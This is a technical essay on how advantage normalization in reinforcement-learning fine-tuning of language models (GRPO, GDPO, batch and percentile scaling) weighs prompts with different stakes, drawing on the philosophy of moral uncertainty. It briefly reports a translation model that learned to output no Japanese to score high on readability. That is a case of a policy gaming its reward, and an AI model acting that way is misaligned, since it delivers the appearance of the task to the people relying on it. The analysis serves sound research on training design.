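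One of their examples also fails. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives no signal either, although they say its advantages would be non-zero, because the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel for every response.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, apply the method to image captions with graded rewards for correctness, coverage and language. They prove that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses in a group with equal total rewards, whereas standardizing each reward separately can give them different advantages. They see this as a benefit, but it also means that a response with a lower total can receive a higher advantage. In the following example, one grader scores three dosing answers for accuracy and style on the same ten-point scale.

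| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Total | Standardized accuracy | Standardized style | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 5.0 | 14.0 | +1.22 | −0.71 | +0.52 |
| Second | 5 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 0 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Third | 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −1.22 | −0.71 | −1.93 |

Training would favour the second answer because its lead of a tenth of a point in style outweighs the first answer's lead of four points in accuracy. A trainer could avoid this by using one divisor for accuracy on all prompts and another for style, provided style varied more on other prompts. With divisors of 3 for accuracy and 1 for style, the first answer would score 1.30 and the second 0.07.

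The full cycle can also occur. Let R, S and T be reward components with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and let A, B and C be the possible responses to a prompt. When a group contains only two of these responses, standardization makes the gap between them the same size for every component. Training would push a policy that alternates between A and B towards B, one that alternates between B and C towards C, and one that alternates between A and C towards A.

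GDPO gives each prompt its own divisors before its last step, so that step does not make it a broad method. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, works out the single-reward case. If M of the B groups in a batch are not silent, GDPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M). When three quarters of the groups are silent, all the advantages double, so the poem still counts as much as the dosing prompt.

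Standardizing components separately does solve a problem when they come from unrelated graders. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed the same within-prompt rescaling in *MO-GRPO*, before GDPO and without the batch-wide step. They had trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the total. One model learned to write no Japanese at all, which avoided difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability.

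For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula from Ichihara and colleagues gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the GRPO advantage. When each reward is standardized separately, both correlations are 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues say this method preserves the order of preferences, by which they mean that changing the zero or unit of any component does not change the resulting order. That order can still differ from the order of the original totals, as it does with the dosing answers. Giving each grader one divisor for all prompts would also remove the dependence on units.

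If one requirement clearly has priority, a trainer can avoid setting an exchange rate. Liu and colleagues also test a length reward that a response can earn only if its answer is correct, so a wrong answer gains nothing from being short.

### Plans that every theory rates as worse

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) raises a further objection about sequences of choices. Suppose a person finds two moral theories equally likely and expects news that will raise the probability of one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which theory the news will favour, and her options will depend on which one it is.

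| News favours | Option | Value on first theory | Value on second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| First theory | Steady | 4 | 4 |
| Second theory | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| Second theory | Steady | 4 | 4 |

Each case has two options, so normalizing variance within the situation makes the one-point gap equal to the three-point gap. The person therefore follows the more probable theory and takes the risky option whatever the news. If the first theory is true, the news has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4. The same is true for the second theory. Always taking the steady option is worth 4 under both theories, so the method leads to a worse plan whichever theory is true.

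The same can happen in training if the weights on reward components vary between prompts. Suppose a trainer weights accuracy at 0.6 and readability at 0.4 for technical questions, and reverses the weights for letters. Accuracy corresponds to the first theory, readability to the second, and the two kinds of prompt to the two kinds of news. With separate standardization, training favours the risky response for both kinds of prompt. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy and readability then each average 3, whereas the steady responses would have averaged 4 on each.

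Using the same divisor for a component on all prompts prevents this. By symmetry, accuracy and readability have the same spread across the two kinds of prompt combined, so they get the same divisor. The steady response then beats the risky one 4 to 3.4 on technical questions, and the same holds for letters.

### The case for narrow methods

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that narrow methods have a practical advantage. To use a narrow method, a person needs to know only the values of the options in front of her, whereas a broad method requires her to know roughly where an option falls in the distribution of all the options she might ever face.

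They reply that they are proposing a criterion of what is right, rather than a decision procedure that a person can follow in practice. A criterion can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly, so a person might accept the broad form as her criterion and use a narrow method as a rule of thumb.

Per-prompt standardization loses most of its practical advantage in fine-tuning. A batch of 512 prompts with eight responses each contains 4,096 rewards, so a trainer can calculate a shared spread with almost no extra computation. The shared spread will also be a steadier estimate than the spread of any one group of eight.

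How well per-prompt division works as a rule of thumb depends on how much the prompts' spreads differ. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares training methods with and without a learned baseline, notes that with right-or-wrong rewards and groups of at most 16, any group with both outcomes has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so per-prompt division changes the relative weights of such groups by a factor of about two at most, a limit that doesn't apply to graded rewards.

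### Which options set the scale

A broad method has to specify the options over which it measures spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give another reason for the fixed prior distribution described earlier. If the scale could shift, a person might be required to choose one option knowing that afterwards, under the new scale, she would wish she had chosen another.

Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on probabilities she held in the past. He argues that the alternatives also fail. If we measure variance over every possible option, it is undefined for theories such as total utilitarianism, which put no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If we measure it over all the plans available at the start, options the person can no longer reach still affect what she should choose.

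These objections are weaker if the trainer calculates the divisor once, under the reference policy. Keeping a constant throughout a run is ordinary practice, and it helps the trainer pursue one objective consistently.

Like GRPO, batch-wide scaling measures spread over the current policy's samples, so its scale also drifts as the policy changes, but this drift does much less harm. If dangerous answers fell from half of all dosing answers to 1%, the shared standard deviation of the two example prompts would fall from 2.83 to 0.57. The step size would increase fivefold for both prompts, so their relative weights would stay the same. In a large batch, the update still points in the direction that raises average expected reward fastest.

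*SeeUPO* (2026), which studies training for multi-turn tasks, makes a related argument about convergence. Dividing all advantages by one constant leaves the best policy for an update unchanged, but dividing by factors that differ between queries can change it. This assumes that the objective contains only the advantages. If it also includes a KL penalty, a shrinking shared divisor weakens that penalty, as a shrinking σ does under GRPO, but equally for all prompts.

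### Batch-wide standard deviations

The AReaL training library already lets users choose between these forms. Its documentation has separate settings for the mean and the standard deviation, each of which can come from the group, from the batch or from neither (Zeng, 2025, *Group Relative Policy Optimization Done Right (Dr.GRPO)*). Taking both from the group gives GRPO, and using the group mean with no standard deviation gives Dr. GRPO. A group mean with a batch standard deviation gives batch-wide scaling, which *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) recommends.

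*Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral, describes normalizing advantages over each minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. The developers chose this because per-prompt division gives extra weight to easy and hard questions. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes over the whole batch and notes that with about 1,000 samples, the batch's mean and standard deviation are nearly constant. The divisor therefore hardly depends on which prompts are in the batch.

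The shared standard deviation can be computed from either the centred rewards or the original ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* uses all the original rewards in a minibatch, so its standard deviation includes differences between the prompts' averages. Suppose half of all answers are correct, but only 1% of groups are evenly split, and in every other group all answers get the same reward. The original rewards then have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the centred ones 0.05, so dividing by the centred one makes the update ten times as large. The prompts' relative weights are the same either way, but late in training, when the answers in most groups all get the same reward, the centred version can magnify the few remaining signals.

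### Running averages

A running average steadies a divisor by including rewards from earlier steps, but it doesn't by itself give all prompts the same divisor. *DCPO* (2025) combines the current rewards on a prompt with all earlier rewards on the same prompt, so the divisor drifts more slowly, but each prompt still has its own.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also tests a method that uses a running average to decide which prompts to sample. Each prompt's new estimated spread is nine tenths of the old estimate plus one tenth of the newly measured spread. The trainer samples prompts in proportion to these estimates and divides the advantages by the group's own standard deviation as usual. A prompt with twice the spread appears twice as often but has half the weight each time. With large groups, the prompts therefore have about the same relative weights over many batches as under centring with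 uniform sampling.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, come closer to the philosophers' proposal. They sort users into clusters with similar preferences and keep a running mean μₚ and standard deviation σₚ for each cluster. Every reward from that cluster uses these two numbers, whatever the prompt. If the current group has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the new advantage is

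(σ/σₚ) · (GRPO advantage) + (μ − μₚ)/σₚ

The first term restores the differences in spread between prompts that GRPO removes, but gives each cluster its own scale. The second term is the same for every response in the group, so by the baseline argument it adds noise without changing the expected gradient. If every response to a prompt earned 2 in a cluster with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, all of them would get an advantage of −1, even though none was better than the others. Subtracting the group's mean and keeping only the cluster's divisor would remove this term. With a single cluster, as Wang and colleagues note, the method reduces to normalization with one running mean and standard deviation for all users.

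### Percentile ranges

A single extreme reward can inflate a shared standard deviation. Suppose rewards in a batch of 512 groups of eight have a spread of 1, but a faulty reward model gives one response a score of 10,000. The shared standard deviation rises to about 146, so every other prompt has almost no effect on that training step.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) avoids this with a percentile range. It describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns video games and simulated control tasks. The agent's *return* is the total reward it expects from a given point on, with later rewards counting slightly less. In each batch, the trainer measures the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns and updates a running average S, with a weight of 0.99 on the old value. The agent's advantages are then

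(return − predicted return) / max(1, S)

With a lower limit of 1, the rule shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones. DreamerV3 also receives a small fixed bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring, and returns must be a suitable size relative to that bonus. When rewards are rare, the standard deviation of returns is close to zero, so dividing by it would magnify errors in the agent's predictions until they outweighed the bonus. If fewer than 5% of returns are positive and the rest are zero, S falls to zero and the limit leaves the returns unchanged.

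Applied to the running example after S has settled, the rules compare as follows.

| Divisor | Dosing advantages | Poem advantages | Poem advantages if the training set contains only poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt's own spread | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | ±1.41 | ±0.035 | ±1 |
| DreamerV3's rule | ±0.5 | ±0.0125 | ±0.1 |

The last column shows a weakness of batch-wide scaling. If every prompt in the training set has low stakes, the shared divisor is small and the method enlarges differences that hardly matter. DreamerV3's limit prevents this, but it requires rewards to be measured in a meaningful unit. Dividing by the percentile range also doesn't shrink the faulty score of 10,000 relative to the other rewards, because they are all divided by the same number. To limit that score's influence, a trainer has to cap it.

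### Sharing a spread among similar prompts

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, propose a compromise for questions about images. Their method, Durian, groups the prompts in a batch by difficulty and uses one standard deviation for each group, but still subtracts each prompt's own mean.

It sorts the prompts into sets in two ways. The first uses the visual complexity of the image, measured by how evenly its variation spreads across features. The quarter of prompts with the simplest images form one set, the quarter with the most complex form another, and the remaining half form a third. The second uses the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability it gives to its own responses, and divides the prompts into sets of equal size. For each set, the trainer pools the rewards and calculates one standard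 deviation. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the two resulting advantages and the original GRPO advantage.

Li and colleagues want to stop nearly unanimous groups from getting very large weights. Pooling prevents this when such groups arise by chance. If two prompts both have a success rate of 30%, one might get one correct answer in a group of eight and the other might get four. GRPO would give the two groups different divisors, but Durian would give them the same pooled divisor.

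Prompts that really are very easy or very hard still get extra weight after pooling. If the prompts were sorted perfectly by difficulty, every prompt in a set would have the same success rate p, and the pooled standard deviation would be √(p(1−p)), the same value GRPO uses in large groups. The better the difficulty measure predicts success, the more closely Durian reproduces GRPO's weights. If the measure were unrelated to success, every set would have about the same standard deviation, and this part of the method would amount to batch-wide scaling.

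## Whether reward numbers mean the same on different prompts

Batch-wide scaling keeps the differences in spread between prompts, which helps only if those differences reflect how much is at stake on each prompt. The dose matters 40 times as much as the poem only if a reward point means the same on both prompts, and that depends on where the rewards come from.

### Automatic checkers

An answer checker's reward of 1 means "correct" on every prompt, but it doesn't measure how much being correct matters. A script that renames holiday photos and a function that calculates insulin doses can both earn a 1, though an error in the second could kill someone.

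Centring gives one more correct answer the same weight on both prompts. This is a reasonable default for mathematics practice problems, because nobody relies on the individual answers and the usual aim is to get as many right as possible. Standardization does not reflect the stakes any better, because the insulin function does not become more important when the model often fails at it. A trainer who thinks the insulin function matters ten times as much can award 10 points for a correct version. Centring preserves that difference, but dividing by the prompt's own spread or range cancels it.

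Checkers that give partial credit may not use the same unit, even nominally. *GoLongRL* (2026), a method for training on long documents, mixes tasks with different metrics, including exact match and ROUGE-L, which measures how far a text overlaps with a reference text. Both metrics run from 0 to 1. But a bad and a good summary might score 0.25 and 0.35 on ROUGE-L, while a wrong and a right answer score 0 and 1 on exact match. Adding these scores together would treat ten such improvements in summaries as worth one correct answer, and nothing in the metrics justifies that rate. Dividing each metric's scores by its own fixed number would remove the dependence on units, as with the mathematics checker and the essay model.

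### What pairwise comparisons determine

Reward models trained on people's choices usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two responses to the same prompt x, it gives the probability P that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Solving for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P / (1 − P))

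A reward gap of 0 means an even split between annotators, and a gap of 1 means a 73% to 27% split. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the gap between two responses' rewards, so adding some number b(x) to every reward on prompt x leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore cannot determine whether a typical dosing answer should score higher than a typical poem. Statisticians describe the same limit with a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison a line. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the data determine all the scores, up to one shared constant, only if every point can be reached from every other along the lines. When all comparisons are within prompts, no line joins responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that if poems are compared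 only with poems and programs only with programs, nothing in the data supports comparing a poem with a program.

A trained network still gives every response some level, and these levels carry information about quality across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. They did this with each of six reward models, three of them trained on pairwise choices. The selected responses had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. First subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairwise choices. Presumably the network applies what it learned about good responses on one prompt to others, since all prompts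 share its parameters.

But reward levels also differ between prompts in ways that human ratings do not. On another set of prompts, average human ratings hardly differed from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Responses to longer prompts scored up to 0.39 standard deviations lower, with no clear difference in human ratings.

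These levels matter a great deal when choosing training data from a mixed pool. They do not affect the update rules compared so far, because centring removes them. Those rules depend instead on whether the gaps are comparable across prompts.

### Annotator consistency as a hidden scale

Suppose each response has a true utility u(x, y), in a unit shared by all prompts, and an annotator perceives it with some random error. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the typical size of this error vary from prompt to prompt. Call it c(x). The annotator chooses the response that seems better, and with a standard assumption about the shape of the errors, the log-odds of choosing y₁ are the difference in true utility divided by c(x). A reward model that fits the choices perfectly has therefore learned

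r(x, y) = u(x, y)/c(x) + b(x)

Doubling both the utilities and the error on one prompt changes no choice probability, so collecting more choices of the same kind cannot show how large each one is. Utility gaps on different prompts are therefore comparable only if annotators are equally consistent on all of them. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which infers utilities from models' choices, states this assumption. Reward modelling usually makes it implicitly by treating consistency as one fixed number, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out.

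The following table shows two explanations of the same choices on two prompts.

| Prompt | Annotators' split | Fitted gap | Explanation 1: equal stakes | Explanation 2: equal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% to 27% | 1.0 | true gap 1, error 1 | true gap 1, error 1 |
| Second | 95% to 5% | 2.9 | true gap 1, error 0.34 | true gap 2.9, error 1 |

With centring, raising the chance of the better response by five percentage points counts 2.9 times as much on the second prompt as on the first. This weighting is correct under the second explanation, but under the first it rewards the model for working on prompts where annotators happen to agree. Standardization gives both prompts the same advantages, which is correct only under the first explanation.

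The algebra is the same for any number of responses. If σᵤ is the spread of true utility on a prompt, the fitted rewards have a spread of σᵤ/c. Dividing the centred rewards by it gives

((u − mean of u)/c) / (σᵤ/c) = (u − mean of u)/σᵤ

Standardization removes the annotators' error c, which is desirable, but it also removes the size of the true differences. It cannot separate differences in consistency from differences in stakes, so it removes both.

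Measured in true utility, centring weights a prompt by 1/c and standardization weights it by 1/σᵤ. So centring is right if annotators are equally consistent on all prompts, and standardization is right if the true spread is the same on all prompts. When both vary, the better rule is roughly the one whose quantity varies less. If annotators' errors varied threefold between prompts and the true spread varied fortyfold, centring would distort the relative weights by at most a factor of three, and standardization by as much as a factor of forty.

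How consistently annotators prefer one response can also be unrelated to how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one pair of responses that differ by an obvious spelling error and another in which one response gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response nearly every time in both pairs, so the fitted gaps would be about equal. Annotators without medical training might instead split 55% to 45% between a sound dose and a dangerous one, giving a gap of 0.2. A reward model trained on their choices would then put the dosing answers no further apart than the poems in the running example, and neither centring nor standardization could restore the difference in importance.

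### Trying to separate consistency from stakes

Agreement between annotators may be only an indirect measure of consistency. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation. If every pair within a topic had the same split, the splits would be about 79% to 21% for the arts and 85% to 15% for law and regulation, with fitted gaps of 1.4 and 1.8. The fitted gaps thus differ by only about 30% between these topics, though single prompts may differ far more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports agreement above 0.8 for general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts, on a measure that gives partial credit for near agreement.

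But agreement also depends on u/c. Experts may disagree more about the arts because their judgements are less steady or because the two reports were closer in quality, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

Differences in consistency between annotators are easier to estimate. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, give each annotator a consistency that depends on personal characteristics and multiply the reward gap by it. One annotator judges many prompts, and several annotators can judge the same pair, so the statistician can estimate who is more consistent. The overall scale is still undetermined unless part of the consistency function is fixed in advance. A prompt's error scale is harder to estimate because it affects every comparison on that prompt equally.

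Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can sometimes reveal it. A margin is an amount by which the true gap must exceed zero before a comparison counts in favour of a response, so the comparison depends on (gap − margin)/c. Take three responses A, B and C to one prompt, and suppose every comparison has a margin of 1. The gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If we add the scores for the two shorter steps and subtract the score for A against C, the gaps cancel:

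(−1 − 1 + 1)/c = −1/c

This gives the value of c. If the margin for A against C were 2 instead, the sum would be zero and would contain no information about c.

The proof requires margins in a unit that is already the same across prompts, and the trainer has no such unit. It also requires several comparisons per prompt, but most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' data have only one pair of responses. In practice, they estimate the scale with a small network that pools prompts with similar features, and keep its output between one half and two. They acknowledge that the estimate may reflect annotators' uncertainty, task difficulty, unclear instructions or errors in the auxiliary models it relies on.

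The scale can also be set by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, which gives a decision-maker's consistency a definite value. This convention would give all prompts a common unit if they shared the same worst and best outcomes. Setting new endpoints for each prompt is range normalization, which assumes that the stakes are equal across prompts without measuring them.

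Real reward models add further distortions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a typical response appears in only one comparison. Nobody therefore observes a split of 73% to 27% on a given pair, and the network has to infer it from similar pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of a training update also depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. Correct and subtly flawed solutions to reasoning problems have similar representations, so these pairs receive the weakest updates even when the model ranks them wrongly, which may leave their fitted reward gaps too small.

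Some reward gaps between responses barely depend on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) attached pairs of responses to other, randomly chosen prompts, and one leading reward model's gaps stayed centred on their original values. A gap that stays the same when the prompt changes cannot be a good measure of what is at stake in that prompt.

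### Rubrics and model judges

Many trainers now replace the reward model with a language model that grades each response, often against a *rubric*, or list of criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that depends on the prompt. Using different criteria for each prompt makes the grading more specific, but it also means that scores on different prompts are in different units.

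Suppose one prompt has four equally weighted criteria, another has 20, and the score is the fraction of criteria a response meets. Meeting one more criterion adds 0.25 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. If the score is instead the number of criteria met, one more criterion adds one point on both. Under centring, this choice of scoring unit changes the prompts' relative weights fivefold.

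Standardization gives the same result for fractions and counts, but there is no more reason to think this result reflects the stakes than to think the fractions or counts do. If the policy meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, the fractions have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.11. Meeting one more criterion then adds 1 standardized unit on the first prompt and 0.45 on the second. The 2.2-to-1 ratio comes from the number of criteria and how often the policy meets them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) combines prompt-specific criteria with GRPO's standardization in this way.

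The unit of Xu and colleagues' own reward also changes during training, because the judge compares each sampled response with the current policy's default answer to the same prompt. The default answer is the one the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The judge compares them twice, once in each order, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the sampled response wins. A response that wins both gets a reward of 1, whether it avoids a fatal error or only chooses a slightly better adjective.

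When all prompts of one kind share a rubric, every response is at least judged on the same criteria. *ActReview* (2026) tests a fixed rubric of this kind for generating peer reviews, as an alternative to its instance-specific ones. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that scores varied between scenarios by one to two orders of magnitude less on a benchmark of therapy conversations, where all scenarios share the same criteria, than on a benchmark of mixed questions. It attributes this to the therapy scenarios being more similar in difficulty, which a shared rubric does not guarantee for other sets of prompts.

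Several studies measure how much of the variation in judges' scores lies between prompts.

| Judge | Test set | Share of variance between prompts | Same share for the reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena | 74% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HelpSteer2 | 46% | about 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HelpSteer2 | 50% | about 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | HelpSteer | 60% | 26% |
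| Claude Haiku 5.5 | HelpSteer | 55% | 26% |

The first row comes from Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The others come from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who used human ratings as reference scores. Replacing the prompt with one fixed instruction changed the share by less than six percentage points for the Claude judges, so most of the clustering must come from the responses.

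These shares concern levels, which centring removes. We can't tell from them whether a five-point gap means the same on two prompts, because they pool the variation within all prompts into one figure. Landesberg's results give a reason to doubt that it does. Within a prompt, a response whose reference score was 0.1 above average was scored only 0.018 above average by the judge. If the judge compresses gaps more on some prompts than on others, its gaps will differ for a reason unrelated to the stakes.

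What the numbers mean also depends on the judge's instructions. The grader in the running example gives scores that reflect consequences. A judge asked only about quality might give a clumsy poem 1 and a fine one 9, the same gap as between a dangerous dose and a sound one. The numbers would then share a scale of quality, and centring would average quality correctly but ignore its consequences.

### Asking people to compare across situations

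To learn how much a better dose matters compared with a better poem, someone has to compare the two. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between responses to the same prompt cannot replace this comparison. Two developers may agree about which response is better on each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. If one model is better on the first prompt and another is better on the second, the developers will prefer different models, even though they would give identical answers to every question about a single prompt. An algorithm that receives only those answers must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them will get the model they like less.

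Such conflicts are common. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's training runs, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts they tracked ended higher than it began.

They also show that if a full set of preferences between models satisfies the expected-utility axioms, it determines the reward function except for one positive factor common to all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. The preferences therefore determine the ratios between reward gaps on different prompts. Per-prompt standardization discards these ratios.

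To measure these ratios, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators said this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one high-value example, the worse response to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a low-value one, both responses answered the question, and the better one was just more formal and informative. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation across all prompts, which gives annotators a similar influence and keeps the differences between prompts, as a broad method should.

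They then tested whether the amounts predict real trade-offs. Two models gave different responses on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. A method that used the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counted as correct for both. This is direct evidence that people can supply a common unit, although the choices alone were enough in most cases.

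Money is an imperfect unit. The annotators did not actually pay, and the method assumes that each additional dollar is worth the same to them. An annotator who cannot recognize a dangerous dose will offer little to avoid it, so prompts about medicine need annotators who know medicine.

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to the same prompt. If annotators ranked the dangerous dose below both poems and the sound dose above both, the gap between the doses would have to be larger than the gap between the poems, whatever the size of the annotators' errors. But this works only if they judge how good it would be to receive each response. A ranking based on how well each response does its own task would not measure the stakes.

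Asking annotators to choose between gambles would require neither money nor absolute ratings. An annotator could choose between improving the poem for certain and improving the dosing answer with probability q. If she is indifferent when q is 1/40, improving the dosing answer is worth 40 times as much to her as improving the poem, which matches the ratio between the gaps in the running example. Inconsistent choices are less of a problem here than in the Bradley–Terry model, because an indifferent annotator should choose each option about half the time, however large her errors are. Whitfill and Slocum leave choices between gambles to future work.

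## Whether a small spread shows low stakes or noise

Even if one grader scores every prompt in the same unit, a small spread of rewards does not prove that little is at stake. It can arise in four ways:

1. The responses are about equally good, like the poems in the running example.
2. The policy has settled on one kind of response. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models how training progresses, describes runs on grade-school mathematics in which rewards within a group vary less as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.
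3. The grader cannot tell the responses apart. Annotators without medical training, for example, may rate a dangerous dose almost as highly as a sound one.
4. The group is too small to include the responses that differ. If one dosing answer in 20 is dangerous, 66% of groups of eight contain no dangerous answer.

Centring alone gives small advantages in all four cases, while standardization gives large ones. Small advantages are right for the poems. When the policy has settled or the grader misses a difference, the group contains no evidence about what matters, and rescaling the rewards cannot add any.

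In the fourth case, centring works on average. A dangerous answer among seven sound ones gets an advantage of about −7, while answers in all-sound groups, which score 8.9 or 9.1, get only ±0.1. Standardization changes these values to −2.65 and ±1. Since two thirds of the groups contain only sound answers, much of the training signal on this prompt after standardization comes from trivial differences between sound answers.

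### How division magnifies grading error

Suppose the true rewards in a large group have a spread of s, and the grader adds an independent random error with standard deviation τ to each. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the recorded spread is √(s² + τ²), and the share of the variance that comes from error is

τ² / (s² + τ²)

Dividing by the recorded spread doesn't change this share within a prompt, but it does change how much error the prompt adds to the shared update. The following figures are for τ = 0.2.

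| True spread s | Recorded spread | Share of variance due to error | Error in centred advantages | Error in standardized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (drug dose) | 4.005 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 (poem) | 0.22 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 | 1 |

If half the prompts in a batch are like the dosing prompt and half like the poem, error makes up 0.5% of the variance of all advantages under centring and 40% under standardization.

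Random error favours no particular response, so in large groups it doesn't change the average direction of a prompt's update. But it increases the recorded spread, which lowers the weight on the poem's expected reward from 10, the value with a perfect grader, to 1/0.22, or about 4.5. The poem's update therefore contains less useful signal as well as more noise.

In practice, the share due to error can be as high as in the poem example. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, study models that learn to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads. Several people usually answer each request, but the existing method picks one of these people at random and grades all eight of the model's lists against that person's suggestions. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages for films, 66% for books and 79% for music.

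Averaging the reward over everyone who answered removes this randomness but creates small fractional rewards. If 40 people answered and only one of them suggested a film that appears in one of the eight lists, that film earns 1/40 at its position. If the other seven lists earn nothing there, standardization gives the film the same advantage as one that all 40 people suggested. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe this fortyfold magnification as a worst case. One run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, while another, with a different model and controls on list length, trained normally.

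### The constant in the denominator

Implementations add a small constant to σ, but it is usually far too small to limit this effect. A constant of 10⁻⁴, which the Reddit recommenders use, lowers the poem's advantages from 1 to 0.999. The constant would have to equal σ to halve them.

*Residual Advantage* (2026), which combines a checker's rewards with guidance from a teacher model, uses a constant of 10⁻⁶ and groups of eight. A correct answer earns the full reward of 1 up to a length of 8,000 tokens, and the reward then falls steadily to zero at 12,000. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but one is 8,040 tokens long and the others are under the limit. The long answer earns 0.99 and gets an advantage of −2.47, the same as a wrong answer among seven short correct ones. (This implementation calculates the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G. With G, both values would be −2.65.)

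### A false positive among eight failures

An answer checker that awards only 0 or 1 never produces such tiny gaps, but it can make mistakes. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong and the checker marks one of them correct. That response gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, under standardization and 0.875 under centring alone, just as a real lone success would. In an evenly split group, a correct answer gets 1 under standardization and 0.5 under centring. The wrongly accepted response therefore gets 2.65 times the advantage of that correct answer under standardization, and 1.75 times under centring.

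Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that no standardized advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. Standardized advantages add up to zero and their squares add up to G. If one of them is a, the others add up to −a, and their squares total at least a²/(G − 1). So a² + a²/(G − 1) is at most G, and a is at most √(G − 1).

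Such errors matter most on hard prompts, where correct answers are rare. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct answer and accepts a wrong one with probability f, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is p/(p + f(1 − p)).

| Success rate p | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
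| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

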